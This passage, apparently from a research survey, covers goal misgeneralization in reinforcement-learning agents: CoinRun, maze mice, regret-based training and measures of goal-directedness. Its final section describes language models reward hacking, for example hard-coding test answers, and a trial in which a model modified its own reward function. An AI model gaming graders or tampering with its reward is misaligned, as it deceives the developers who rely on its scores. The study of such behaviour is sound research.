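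An agent trained on 100-step episodes behaved almost identically to the one trained on 200-step episodes. Once the monsters were gone, both picked up shields at roughly the rate of an agent moving at random. The nominal weights on apples, monsters and shields were the same for all three agents. The longer episodes worked better because they included time without monsters, when collecting a shield instead of an apple reduces the agent's reward.

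### The effect of the random seed

If training doesn't distinguish between two goals, chance may determine which one an agent pursues. In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) examined the yellow gem result by training more than 1,000 agents and testing them in over 10 million episodes.

The program shrinks each picture from 512 × 512 to 64 × 64 pixels before the agent receives it. Ramanauskas and Şimşek first found that, with the original images, this made lines invisible about half the time but gems only about a fifth of the time. The agents may therefore have gone to the gem partly because it was visible more often. They redrew the objects so that both stayed visible, and used small mazes without dead ends. Their first agent still preferred the yellow gem to the red line.

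They then repeated the training 100 times, changing only the random seed, which sets the network's starting parameters and the training levels. They tested every agent on the same 1,000 new mazes. A trained agent typically reached an object in 4 steps, compared with 96 for an agent moving at random. An agent heading for one object accidentally stepped on an invisible second object about 20% of the time, so the researchers counted reaching one object first in 80% of mazes as a full preference.

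All the agents trained with the same reward. Most strongly preferred the yellow gem to the red line, but several equally capable agents had no preference. When the line was green instead of red, many agents preferred the line and others still preferred the gem.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek propose an explanation based on how computers store images. The network receives three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue, and yellow appears in both the red and the green grid. One agent may learn to find the yellow line from the red grid and another from the green grid. An agent that uses only the red grid can't detect a pure green line on a black background, so it will go to the yellow gem.

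To test this, the researchers trained 100 more agents on black backgrounds and offered them a choice between a red and a green line, which should reveal the grid each agent relied on. They used the results to predict each agent's choice between the yellow gem and the red line. The predictions explained 56% of the variation between agents (R² = 0.56), so the grid is important but leaves much of the variation unexplained. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, although an agent that relied on the green grid should have chosen the gem.

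Where the explanation holds, it is misleading to say that the agent prefers colour to shape. An agent that uses only the green grid can't detect the red line, so it isn't choosing against it.

In a further set of 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable. An experimenter who trained five agents would have about a 1% chance of seeing one like it, which is another reason to use several seeds when comparing reward weights between training runs.

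### How training history divides the credit

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, found that an agent's training history predicts much of what it will pursue. They trained agents to reach one object in a maze, such as a red cross, then trained some of them again with a different object. The 12 possible objects combined four shapes with three colours, and the main analysis covered 108 agents.

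The researchers then put each agent in mazes with two objects, drawn from a larger set that included an unfamiliar colour and two unfamiliar shapes. They ran 100 episodes for each of the 276 possible pairs. For each agent, they gave every object a single score and assumed that the difference between two scores determined the odds of choosing one object over the other. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the more frequent choice in 89.7% of the remaining pairs. These agents had trained with only one object in the maze, so their choices between two objects need not have been this consistent.

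Shape usually mattered more than colour, the reverse of the yellow gem result. The vanishing lines in the original experiment may explain some of the difference, though the networks and objects also differed. Features from the first stage of training kept their influence after the second stage, even when the second object lacked them. When the two objects shared a feature, its influence grew, and the second object's new feature gained less influence than it would have on its own.

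Brown and Young reproduce these effects with a simple model in which an object's score is the sum of the values of its features. Training on an object raises its score to a target level, mostly by increasing the values of the features that the network learns fastest.

Suppose the target is 10 and the network learns shape four times as fast as colour. After training on a red cross, the cross shape has a value of 8 and red has a value of 2. The second stage rewards a black cross, which already scores 8 for its shape and needs 2 more points. The shape gains 1.6 of those points and black gains 0.4.

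| Feature | After the red cross | After the black cross | Trained on the black cross alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross | 8 | 9.6 | 8 |
| Red | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Black | 0 | 0.4 | 2 |

The agent would now choose a red cross, which scores 11.6, over the black cross it was most recently trained to reach, which scores 10.

The full model also allows training on one feature to change the value of another. It uses 57 fitted numbers for all 298 agents, including some that trained with a second, unrewarded object in the maze. It also predicted the preferences of agents with two stages of training when it was fitted only to agents with one. A version that ignored the order of the stages did nearly as well, so order explains little of the overall variation. The researchers trained only one agent for each training history, so a single agent's preferences may partly reflect its seed.

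Under the model, a network trained on CoinRun's 10-point reward could end up valuing the end of the level at 8 and the coin at 2 because it learns one faster than the other, whatever numbers the designer wrote. If so, two networks with different designs could behave as if they had different reward weights after identical training.

### How many distinguishing levels are enough

The obvious remedy is to train on some *distinguishing levels*, in which the intended goal and the proxy goal require different behaviour. In CoinRun, making 2% of the training levels distinguishing was enough to help greatly. Abdel Sadek and colleagues used three small grid environments to study when such levels become too rare to help. They varied the share of distinguishing levels in training from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% for comparison, and tested the agents on distinguishing levels.

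| Environment | Rewarded goal | Proxy goal | Share needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top left corner | About 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | About 1% |
| Keys and Chests | Open chests | Collect keys as well as chests | About 10% |

These figures are for *domain randomization*, the standard method, which trains agents on levels drawn at random from a fixed mixture. Below the threshold, agents still did well on ordinary levels and scored well on the proxy goal in distinguishing levels, so they had kept their skills.

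The threshold was lower for the dish, even though the network received six copies of the dish's position to make it especially prominent. This is possibly because the cheese and dish moved around together in ordinary levels, so the agent always had to look for an object. With the cheese in the corner, an agent could succeed without learning to recognize cheese.

The paper also proves a theorem about why rare distinguishing levels may not help. Returns are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and a policy is near-optimal if its average training return is within ε of the best possible. If the share of distinguishing levels is at most ε, at least one near-optimal policy pursues the proxy goal perfectly.

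Suppose the tolerance ε is 0.02 and 1% of training levels are distinguishing. In the other 99%, a policy that always goes to the corner earns as much as the best policy. In a distinguishing level it loses at most 1 point, by earning 0 where the best policy earns 1. Its average loss in training is therefore at most 0.01, which is within the tolerance. If 90% of levels after training are distinguishing, and going to the corner loses more than 0.5 points in each, its average loss is more than 0.45.

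If 10% of the training levels distinguished between the two goals, and the policy scored 0.5 points below the best possible on each of them, its average return in training would be 0.05 below the best. Training that came within 0.02 of the best return would rule out such a policy.

The theorem doesn't predict which near-optimal policy training will find, and the designer can't look up or set ε. But the theorem fits the experiments, where misgeneralization appeared as levels that distinguish the two goals became rare. Training for much longer, which should bring the policy closer to the best return, made agents slightly more robust in Cheese on a Dish.

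The calculation also shows that the average loss depends on both the number of distinguishing levels and how much reward the proxy policy loses in each one. Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random within a region around the upper right corner and gradually enlarged the region. Once the region has more than a few squares, the cheese is away from the exact corner in most levels, yet agents kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large. An agent that heads for the corner loses little reward when the cheese is a few steps away, so training puts little pressure on it to change.

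As an agent learns, it can also become more or less likely to meet situations that distinguish the two goals. In another environment from Shah and colleagues, an agent earned reward by chopping trees, which grew back faster when more were left. Early in training, the agent chopped so poorly that there were usually ten trees, and getting better at chopping always increased its reward. As its skill grew, it cut down nearly all the trees and got almost no reward for a long time. Eventually it learned to leave the trees alone when six or fewer remained. It could recover only because it was still learning and the trees always kept growing back, if slowly. In versions where regrowth could stop completely, the agent drove the trees extinct.

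### Changing the reward instead of the levels

Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, considered the case where a designer can't add training levels that distinguish the two goals. They used the maze in which the cheese lies in a region around the upper right corner. Two thirds of the way through training, they showed GPT-4, a language model, examples of the agent's routes. In 80% of queries, GPT-4 identified that the cheese and its location were correlated.

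The researchers then ran the agent in mazes with the cheese in random places, without training it there. GPT-4 compared pairs of routes, and its preferences served to train a network that predicts reward. For the rest of training, in the original mazes, the agent received

λ·(learned reward) + (1 − λ)·(original reward).

With λ = 1, the agent did better in test mazes for 7 of the 10 region sizes. There was no improvement when the cheese was always in the same place, because no reward for routes in those mazes can distinguish the cheese from the corner. With λ = 0.5, there was no improvement for regions smaller than size 4. Nait El Barj and Sautory's explanation is that the learned penalties were so rare and mild that the original reward outweighed them. The two rewards had equal nominal weights but very unequal influence, as happened with the length and correctness rewards in language models.

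The reported comparison is between one agent trained this way and one ordinary agent, so some of the differences may be due to the seed. The method is still a useful example of a correction made through the reward function. Like the split of 10 points in CoinRun, it can help only if training includes some situations where the goals differ.

### Choosing levels by regret

Designers may not know in advance what proxy an agent will learn. Abdel Sadek and colleagues therefore studied training methods that search for levels where the agent is doing worse than it could. The *regret* of a policy π in a level θ is the return it misses:

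regret(π, θ) = (best possible return in θ) − (return of π in θ).

*Minimax-regret* training aims for the policy whose largest regret in any level is as small as possible. One program trains the agent, while another, the adversary, chooses levels where the agent's regret is high. If the mouse always runs to the corner, its regret is zero when the cheese is there and large when the cheese is elsewhere. The adversary will therefore choose mazes with the cheese elsewhere until the mouse learns to go to the cheese, even if the designer doesn't know that the corner is the proxy.

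Choosing levels where the agent earns the lowest return would work less well than choosing levels where its regret is highest. In a maze where a wall seals off the cheese, every policy earns 0, so an adversary that minimizes return could choose such mazes forever and the agent would learn nothing. An adversary that maximizes regret would gain nothing by choosing these mazes, because regret in them is also 0.

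The guarantee has a short proof. The policy can observe which level it is in, so a single policy could in principle act optimally in every level, and the smallest possible worst-case regret is therefore 0. If training finds a policy within 0.02 of this minimum, its regret is at most 0.02 in every level, and so at most 0.02 on average over any mixture of levels, including the mixture it meets after training. The proof does not depend on how rare distinguishing levels were in the original mixture.

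The method would also strengthen the training signal that corrects errors in an agent's reward weights. The delivery robot that undervalued a minute lost an average of only 0.004 points per trip, because it met the shortcut it wrongly refused once in 50 trips. An adversary could choose towns where the robot meets that shortcut on every trip, which would raise the average loss to 0.2. But the guarantee limits lost reward directly and errors in the weights only indirectly. If a small error loses little reward in every available town, training may leave it in place.

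The guarantee applies only to levels that the adversary can choose, so it doesn't cover situations the agent will face later that no simulator can produce. When the agent can't observe everything about a level, even the best single policy may have some regret, and the bound weakens by that amount. The bound also weakens if the adversary finds only an approximately worst level.

The reward must also be right in the unusual levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that it is, but acknowledge that reward functions may be wrong in such cases. This matters when a designer has adjusted the weights until behaviour looked acceptable in familiar towns, because an adversary would train the robot heavily on unfamiliar combinations of time and energy, where nobody has checked whether the weights reflect what the designer wants.

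### Regret-based training in practice

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested two existing methods. Robust prioritized level replay samples levels from the original mixture, estimates the agent's regret in each, and keeps those with the highest estimates for training. ACCEL does the same and also randomly edits the stored levels, for example by moving a wall. In the main experiments, these edits could not turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one.

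Both methods usually trained agents on a much higher share of distinguishing levels than the original mixture contained. In Cheese in the Corner, both produced agents that went to the cheese when only 1% of the original levels were distinguishing, while domain randomization needed 10%. Some versions of the two methods succeeded with even fewer. When the researchers tested one agent from each method with the cheese in different positions in the same maze, those trained with the better methods reached it in more positions, so the improvement was gradual.

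The methods failed in some cases where the adversary could only keep or copy levels it had drawn, because it almost never drew a distinguishing one. When its edits could create distinguishing levels, ACCEL could prevent misgeneralization even if the original mixture had none.

Estimating regret was a bigger problem because it requires knowing the best possible return. In practice, the estimate uses the highest return achieved on the level so far. Suppose the best possible return in a level is 0.9, but the agent always collects every key first and earns 0.5. The highest return so far is then 0.5, so the estimated regret is 0 although the true regret is 0.4. The adversary will therefore discard the level, even though the agent needs to train on it.

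This is roughly what the researchers think went wrong in Keys and Chests, where chests are scarcer in the distinguishing levels, so agents rarely achieve a high return by chance. With the practical estimate of regret, ACCEL did worse than domain randomization. With exact regret, computed by a program that solved each level, ACCEL was robust in all three environments, even at the smallest positive share of distinguishing levels tested. The failure therefore seems to lie mainly in the estimate, but exact regret has little practical use, because a designer who could solve every level exactly would have little need to train an agent.

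*Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) notes that regret cannot be computed exactly in complex environments because doing so requires the optimal policy. Its method instead chooses levels that the agent sometimes solves but has not mastered. This could be a poor way to correct a proxy goal. A mouse that always goes to the corner would almost never reach cheese elsewhere, so the levels that could correct it would seem too difficult to practise on.

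*Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) works on better estimates of regret. It also states the guarantee in terms of an equilibrium, where neither the agent nor the adversary can do better by changing its policy alone. Under certain conditions on the reward, an agent at equilibrium can solve every solvable level, but training may not reach an equilibrium.

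### A wrong goal or a habit

The researchers who introduced the term "goal misgeneralization" are careful not to assume that the agent has a goal, although the term suggests one. Shah and colleagues count behaviour as consistent with a goal if it performs some task well, whether or not the network represents that task or wants anything. To exclude incapable agents, they also require that the agent could have achieved the intended goal in the new situation, perhaps after a little further training. Langosco and colleagues say that their experiments do not demonstrate that a network has learned to carry out optimization.

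Habit could explain some of the results. An agent in CoinRun can reach the end by moving right and jumping over obstacles, without representing the end as a place it is trying to reach. *SYMPOL*, a method described in *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026), produces policies as decision trees that people can read. In a grid where the goal and the lava never moved, the learned rules solved that layout, but reading them showed that the agent had not learned to seek the goal. This is perhaps unsurprising, since it trained on only one layout. The mouse's behavior is harder to explain as habit, because it reached the corner in mazes it had never seen, where no fixed sequence of turns would have worked.

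Langosco and colleagues suggest a statistical way to separate the two explanations. They compare how probable a path is if the agent is heading for some goal with how probable it is if the agent is following a rule that merely assigns actions to positions. In a small grid, the method gave a probability of 0.9999 that a policy was goal-directed when it reliably went to the goal's old location, and 0.07 for a policy that had memorized one route and got stuck when it started elsewhere. The researchers made these example paths to check the definition, so the result doesn't show that the CoinRun agents were goal-directed. They add that the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

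The agents that collected useless keys and shields resemble an animal that keeps pressing a lever after the food has lost its value. A planner whose only goal was apples would have stopped collecting shields once the monsters were gone. The results are good evidence against a planner with the intended goal, but they don't show whether the agent had a habit of picking up shields or planned with shields as a goal in themselves. In Keys and Chests, the screen shows the keys that the agent already holds, and the agent occasionally spent the rest of an episode trying to reach those pictures. This favours habit, because it looks more like a response to the sight of keys than a sensible plan, although a planner that treated the pictures as collectable keys might do the same.

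Shah and colleagues describe another agent that had to visit coloured spheres in a hidden order. During training it could follow an expert that knew the order. When the researchers replaced the expert with a partner that always went the wrong way, the agent followed it through an obstacle course and kept losing points. The agent received its past rewards as an input, so it had the information it needed to notice the mistake. When the researchers instead flipped its view upside down, it got stuck, which is simply a loss of capability. The agent's skill in following its partner fits a goal of imitation, but following whoever is there could also be a habit.

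In the same paper, the language model Gopher received ten worked examples in which it asked for the values of two unknown variables before evaluating an expression. Given "6 + 2", which has no unknown variables, it still asked "What's 6?" before giving the answer. Shah and colleagues describe the misgeneralized goal as asking the user at least one question, but a rule such as "ask, then answer" explains the behaviour just as well. This case also involved no reward training.

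Brown and Young found that agents chose consistently enough for a set of scores to predict their choices between new pairs of objects. These scores resemble preferences, but in Brown and Young's own model, an object's score depends on how similar it is to the objects the agent trained on. The consistency is therefore not clearly better evidence of goals, since a network that simply moved towards whatever most resembled its training target would choose just as consistently, without estimating what reaching an object would bring.

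Testing which detours an agent will make could help to separate the explanations. In Keys and Chests, for example, an experimenter could place spare keys at different distances from the agent's path and record how many extra steps it takes to collect each one. An agent that weighs keys against delay should accept detours only up to a consistent length, given the discount factor. The experimenter could estimate η from some mazes and use it to predict choices in others, including mazes where the agent has to turn away from a visible key to reach it. If one value of η predicted the agent's choices in all the mazes, the agent would satisfy the behaviour claim with weights its designer never wrote. If the agent took every nearby key it could see but missed keys around a corner that were the same number of steps away, a habit would be the better explanation.

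## Measuring goal pursuit and looking inside the network

The experiments with keys and shields did not settle whether the agents weighed outcomes or followed habits. Some researchers have tried to measure how well a goal explains a policy's choices, and others have looked inside networks for the goal itself. Neither group was looking for reward weights, but an experimenter could adapt both approaches to do so.

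### How well a goal predicts behaviour

MacDermott and colleagues base their measure, *maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG), on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's argument that it is reasonable to attribute a goal to a system to the extent that doing so helps predict its behaviour. To apply this, they need to know what an agent with a given goal would do, without assuming that it is perfect. So for each level of success the agent could reach, they take the most random policy that reaches it, which lets them assume nothing about the agent beyond how well it achieves the goal.

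For a single decision, these are the Boltzmann-rational policies, with probabilities proportional to exp(β·U), where U is the action's expected utility. A large positive β gives a nearly perfect optimizer, β = 0 gives random choice, and a negative β gives a policy that prefers worse actions. The measure uses whichever β best predicts the observed policy and compares its predictions with a random guess among the n available actions:

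MEG = max over β of E[ log π_β(a) − log(1/n) ],

where a is the action the observed policy takes. For a series of decisions, the terms add up, and U also includes what the agent can expect from its later choices.

In MacDermott and colleagues' example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and runs towards it 80% of the time. The utility is 1 if the mouse gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't. With β = log 2, the model predicts that the mouse will run towards the cheese with probability 2/(2 + 0.5) = 0.8, which matches its actual behaviour. The average log-probability of the model's predictions is 0.8·log 0.8 + 0.2·log 0.2 = −0.50, compared with log 0.5 = −0.69 for a random guess. MEG is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always gets the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two actions.

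A mouse that runs away from the cheese 80% of the time also scores 0.19, because β = −log 2 predicts its behavior equally well. A policy that minimizes a utility can therefore score as highly as one that maximizes it, since MEG measures how unlikely the result is to be an accident. MacDermott and colleagues note that the score could be made negative for any policy that does worse than random choice.

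### Scoring candidate weights

To look for training weights, an experimenter could calculate MEG for many candidate weightings and see which scores highest. A single choice is not enough to identify the weights. If the delivery robot always takes the hill road (10 minutes, 30 units of energy) over the canal path (16 minutes, 18 units), it scores 0.69 for every weight on time except 2/3, where the routes tie. Its choice fits a large positive β for weights above 2/3 and a large negative β for weights below.

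Suppose instead that the robot visits four towns equally often. Each town has a shortcut that saves one minute, at a cost of 1, 3, 5 or 7 extra units of energy. The robot takes the two cheaper shortcuts and refuses the other two. The same β has to fit all four choices, which gives these scores:

| Candidate weight on time | MEG per choice |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.16 |
| 0.7 | 0.35 |
| 0.8 | 0.69 |
| 0.9 | 0.07 |

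Every weight between 0.75 and 0.83 gets the maximum score, because each predicts the four choices perfectly. Testing a shortcut with a penalty of four extra units would narrow the range. The experimenter should also check that the best β is positive, since a robot that made the opposite choice in every town would get the same scores.

Because β can vary, the overall size of the weights also doesn't affect the score. With β fixed at 1, the average log-probability for the mouse that always gets the cheese would be −0.13, and doubling the utility would raise it to −0.018 without changing the goal. MEG stays the same because halving β cancels the doubling.

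A high score in these towns could still come from a habit of accepting shortcuts that add less than four units, so the best-scoring weights would also have to predict the robot's choices in other towns. If robots trained under several sets of weights internalized them, each robot's best-scoring range should include the weights used to train it.

MacDermott and colleagues did not run such a test, and no published study seems to use MEG in this way. *Promptable Behaviors* (2023) uses a related method to infer a person's preferences. It searches for the input weights that make a preference-conditioned policy most likely to produce the person's demonstrated actions. Applying this method to another trained robot would show which setting of the policy the robot most resembles, but not whether the policy or the robot optimizes those weights.

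### When the best-scoring goal is not the training goal

MacDermott and colleagues tested MEG in a small grid where an agent must reach a goal region while avoiding a cliff. They varied the size of the region and calculated an optimal policy for each version. They then measured each policy's MEG for the true reward and for the best-fitting utility that a small neural network could find.

| Size setting of the goal region | MEG for the true reward | MEG for the fitted utility |
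|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

All four policies were optimal for the true reward, but in the three larger regions another utility predicted the agent's behaviour better. The agent always went to the nearest goal squares, so a utility that rewarded only those squares made sharper predictions. Searching a wide class of utilities can therefore select a narrower goal than the one used in training. Restricting the search to weights on time and energy avoids much of this.

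The measure also favours some proxies. Suppose the robot's route affects its energy use only through the metres it climbs. A theorem by MacDermott and colleagues then implies that some utility over time and climbing scores at least as highly as any utility over time and energy.

MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that MEG describes a policy only in the situations where it is measured. They suggest that measuring it under changes to the environment might separate true goals from ones that merely fit the observed behavior. Calculating MEG also requires running other policies in the environment and may be impractical for large problems.

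A low score can also reflect a lack of skill. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) found that language models moving towards a goal in a grid chose fewer optimal actions as the grids got larger and had more obstacles. The goal was the same throughout, so the decline doesn't show that the models pursued it less. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) tries to correct for this by comparing an agent's performance with what it could achieve by making full use of its measured capabilities. A score of 1 means the agent makes full use of them, 0 means it performs no better than chance, and a negative score means it performs worse than chance. An agent that is bad at measuring blocks can still score 1 for building a tall tower if it does its best with the measurements it has. Applying this method to the delivery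 robot would require separate tests of how well it reads maps and estimates energy use.

### Comparing agents with rules and random policies

The test that Langosco and colleagues use to separate agents, which head for some goal, from devices, which follow a fixed rule, takes account of how flexible each explanation is. For a path τ, they calculate

p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ | R)·η(R)

p_device(τ) = Σ p(τ | d)·η(d).

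The first sum covers possible reward functions R, and the second covers possible rules d. The *prior* η is the probability of each one before anyone has seen the path. Almost any path fits some rule, but there are so many rules that each has a tiny prior probability. If a robot has four possible moves and every rule is equally likely, a path through 15 new squares has a probability of 1 in 4¹⁵, or about one in a billion, under the device explanation. The same path is far more probable under a goal that predicts it.

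The test gave the expected answers for the example paths. But each possible reward function in the grid favoured a single square, so the experiment included no trade-offs.

If the possible reward functions were weighted sums of time and energy, the same formula could give a probability for each set of weights. But the rules it covers are very simple, so a policy with a habit such as "head for the corner" could count as an agent because the habit works from many starting positions.

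In *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, Xu and Rivera (2024) train a classifier to distinguish policies drawn at random from policies calculated to be nearly optimal for randomly drawn rewards. If the two groups are the same size and the classifier gives a policy a probability p of coming from the nearly optimal group, the policy's goal-directedness score is p/(1 − p). For example, a probability of 0.8 gives a score of 4.

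The method was tested on 10,000 random environments, each with ten states and four actions. The most useful clue was whether a policy chose actions that left it in the same state. Policies rated as goal-directed did this less often. The next most useful clue was how many other states were within reach. Combining clues improved accuracy by only 1 to 4 percentage points.

Xu and Rivera also fine-tuned a language model, LLaMA-2-7B, on mathematics problems. They computed the training loss on every token of the answer for some versions and on only one random token for others. A classifier reading the models' internal activations could largely tell the two kinds apart, even for models trained on a different set of mathematics problems. Xu and Rivera treat the single-token loss as similar to a sparse reward, which they expect to favour planning further ahead. But the experiment did not show that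 the single-token models planned further ahead, so the classifier may have detected only a side effect of the training method.

Their measure tests whether a policy looks like the product of some reward, so it can't identify the weights. An experimenter could instead train the classifier on policies that are optimal for different weights, much as Lu and colleagues trained a network to infer weights from behaviour. As with that network, inferring the weights correctly would not rule out that the policies had learned a separate habit for each set of weights.

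*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively, and that definitions based on a system's internal workings also have trouble separating goal-directed systems from others. This objection is weaker for reward weights, because an experimenter can compare how well two sets of weights predict a robot's choices in new towns without deciding whether the robot really has goals. But the experimenter still chooses which explanations to compare.

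### What to look for inside a network

Evidence from inside a network could support three conclusions. The network may perform search, which means generating possible plans, evaluating them and choosing the best. It may represent a goal, such as the location the agent is heading for. Or it may represent trade-off weights, such as how much extra energy to use to save a minute.

A network can have one of these without the others. A robot could store the customer's address and follow a learned rule for getting closer to it, without comparing routes. It could also search for the shortest route without any measure of energy use. To look for trade-off weights, an experimenter could start with signals that differ between robots trained on different weights. Testing the mechanism claim also requires altering those signals.

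### An actor and a critic with different proxies

In CoinRun, the critic learned to assign high value to the wall at the end of the level, while the actor learned to keep moving right. Langosco and colleagues compared the critic's estimates for 950 images from different stages of levels, with and without a visible coin, and found no discernible difference.

The difference between the actor and the critic matters because the critic's estimates guide the actor's training. The actor learned an imperfect proxy for what the critic rated highly, which was in turn an imperfect proxy for the coin. But the critic's training included no images from beyond the wall, so its lower estimates there may be partly due to the images being unfamiliar.

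A critic trained on a weighted sum of rewards learns to predict that sum, so a researcher might recover the weights from its estimates. Recovering them would not show that the actor makes the same trade-off. The CoinRun result shows that a network can represent the value of a situation without the policy acting on it. That result is not evidence that the actor searches or contains trade-off weights.

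### A maze network with a movable goal

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied one of the mouse networks that Langosco and colleagues had trained. During this network's training, the cheese was always in the top-right 5 × 5 region of the maze.

The researchers tested it in about 5,000 mazes where the route to the cheese and the route to the corner separated. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. A simple statistical model using three distances predicted with 82.4% accuracy whether the mouse would reach the cheese. One was the straight-line distance to the cheese from the point where the routes separated. This distance affected the mouse's choice even after the researchers accounted for the number of steps.

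An agent that weighed the cheese against the delay in reaching it would respond to the number of steps to the cheese, not to its straight-line distance through walls. The effect of straight-line distance therefore suggests that the sight of nearby cheese triggered the behaviour, which fits a habit better than a consistent trade-off.

Mini and colleagues found that 11 of the 128 channels at a point about halfway through the network tracked the location of the cheese. A channel here is a grid of signals that corresponds roughly to the layout of the maze. To test whether the network used these channels, the researchers replaced the channels' signals with signals from other mazes. This changed the mouse's most likely move at the decision point in 40% of 200 mazes when the other maze had the cheese in a different place, but in only 11% when it had the cheese in the same place.

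They could also redirect the mouse by raising just one of the layer's 32,768 signals. The mouse would then often ignore the real cheese and head for the place that corresponded to the altered signal, but it was easier to redirect to places near its usual path to the corner. Moving the real cheese worked better than changing all 11 channels, so other parts of the network must also track the cheese.

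These channels are good evidence that the network represents the goal's location, but they may work more like perception than desire. Changing one is like showing the mouse cheese in a different place. The mouse responds much as it would to real cheese, which it also sometimes ignores.

Another experiment comes closer to testing for trade-off weights. The researchers recorded how the network's signals changed when they added cheese to a maze. Subtracting this change from the network's signals made the mouse much less likely to go to the cheese, but adding it had no effect. They made a similar set of signals for the corner. Adding this set made the mouse more likely to go to the corner, but subtracting it did not make the mouse less likely to go there. If either set had acted as an adjustable weight, both adding and subtracting it should have had an effect, unless the weight was already too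 high or too low for further changes to matter. The study did not look for search, and its results do not show trade-off weights.

### Plans in Sokoban networks

Sokoban is a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them, so one wrong push can make a level impossible to finish. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained a network with a model-free algorithm. The reward was −0.1 for each step, 1 for putting a box on a target, −1 for taking one off and 10 for finishing the level.

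The researchers distinguish a plan (a sequence of future actions) from search. They trained *probes*, simple models that take a network's internal signals as input, to predict which way each box would move from each square. The best probe predicted more than 90% of box moves 50 steps in advance.

To test whether the network used this information, the researchers changed the signals so that the probe predicted a different direction. The box then moved in the new direction 49% of the time on average. Some failures were moves that would obviously have trapped a box. When the researchers tried all three alternative directions and counted any success that avoided such a trap, the figure rose to 82%. These results are strong evidence that the network stores a plan and acts on it.

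They found much less evidence of search. They found no signal for the value of each plan and no sign that the network held several complete plans at once. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not search by generating several plans and choosing the one with the highest predicted value.

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out much of how the same network builds its plan. Each of its "path channels" corresponds to a direction, and a strong signal on a square means that a box or the player will move that way from there. When the researchers erased the stored signals in 59 path channels, the share of levels solved fell by 57.6%. Erasing the signals in 37 other channels reduced it by only 10.5%, while doing the same to 37 randomly chosen path channels reduced it by 41.3%.

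The network starts short paths at the boxes and at the targets, then extends them one square at a time until they meet. Obstacles produce negative signals, which travel back along a path and erase its last few steps, so another path can replace it. Where paths conflict, the one with the stronger signal suppresses the others. The researchers found similar channels and mechanisms in four more networks trained from different random seeds.

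This competition between partial paths looks more like search than the earlier results suggested. The 2024 definition of search, however, also requires the network to evaluate where its plans lead. The strength of a path's signal might be such an evaluation, but the evidence does not show that it tracks expected reward. Signal strength also reflects learned preferences, such as continuing in a straight line unless something is in the way. The network does represent its goals in one sense, because some channels mark the locations of the targets.

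The puzzle offers few chances to see a trade-off between parts of the reward, since pushing boxes to their targets quickly earns all of them. One exception is time spent thinking. The network sometimes walked in a circle before touching a box, and its plan improved faster during these circles than at other times. A six-step circle loses 0.6 points, so if finishing earns 10 points and nothing else changes, circling increases the expected reward only if it raises the chance of finishing by more than 6 percentage points.

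In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues retrained the network with an added option to stand still. They set the penalty for standing still between 0.05 and 0.1 and kept the penalty for each move at 0.1. The networks trained with smaller penalties for standing still did it more and walked in circles less. The researchers measured this on levels the networks had not trained on, so the effect of the reward weight carried over to new puzzles of the same kind. A learned habit of standing still at the start of difficult levels could carry over in the same way. The researchers did not look inside these networks for a signal that represents the penalty for standing still, so the results do not show whether the networks weighed that penalty against the chance of finishing.

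## Language models trained by reinforcement learning

The fixed-weight delivery robot can't respond if its designer changes the reward weights after training, but a language model can learn about such a change by reading. Its training text includes descriptions of how developers train language models, and it can reason in words about what its *grader*, the program that scores its responses, is likely to reward.

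Suppose a developer gives a model 1 point for a correct answer and 0.5 points for a short one. The model may learn habits, internalize this trade-off, or learn to work out what the grader rewards and do that. If a long answer is 30 percentage points more likely to be correct, the short answer still earns more on average, so all three types of model give the short one. Their behavior differs only if the model learns that graders have cut the reward for brevity to 0.25. A model that follows its grader then switches to long answers, while a model that internalized the original trade-off or has only a habit keeps giving short ones.

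### What reward hacking shows

Language models sometimes earn a high score without doing the task, for example by writing a program that contains the answers to the tests instead of calculating them. Developers call this *reward hacking*, and it looks like evidence that reward has become the model's goal. Alex Turner, who argued in 2022 that reward need not become a trained agent's goal, disputed this interpretation in December 2025.

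Turner argues that the term covers two behaviours. In *specification gaming*, a model finds an unintended way to satisfy the stated task. In *reward optimization*, a model acts for the sake of the reward signal, for example by searching for the input its reward model scores highest. He considers nearly all observed cases specification gaming. He also cites an experiment in which Anthropic tried to lead its model Claude, step by step, to modify its own reward function. Claude did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials.

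That result is evidence against a strong drive to tamper with the reward, but a model could leave the reward function alone and still choose its actions because they earn reward. Turner acknowledges this and says that nobody yet knows how to test for it reliably, because different motives can produce the same behavior. For example, a model might copy the test answers into its program because it wants a high score, because it interprets the task as passing the tests, or because training reinforced copying answers.

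Turner considers a model's written reasoning ambiguous. If a model writes that it should do something to get more reward, its goal may be reward itself, or it may be using "reward" to mean whatever counts as doing the task well.

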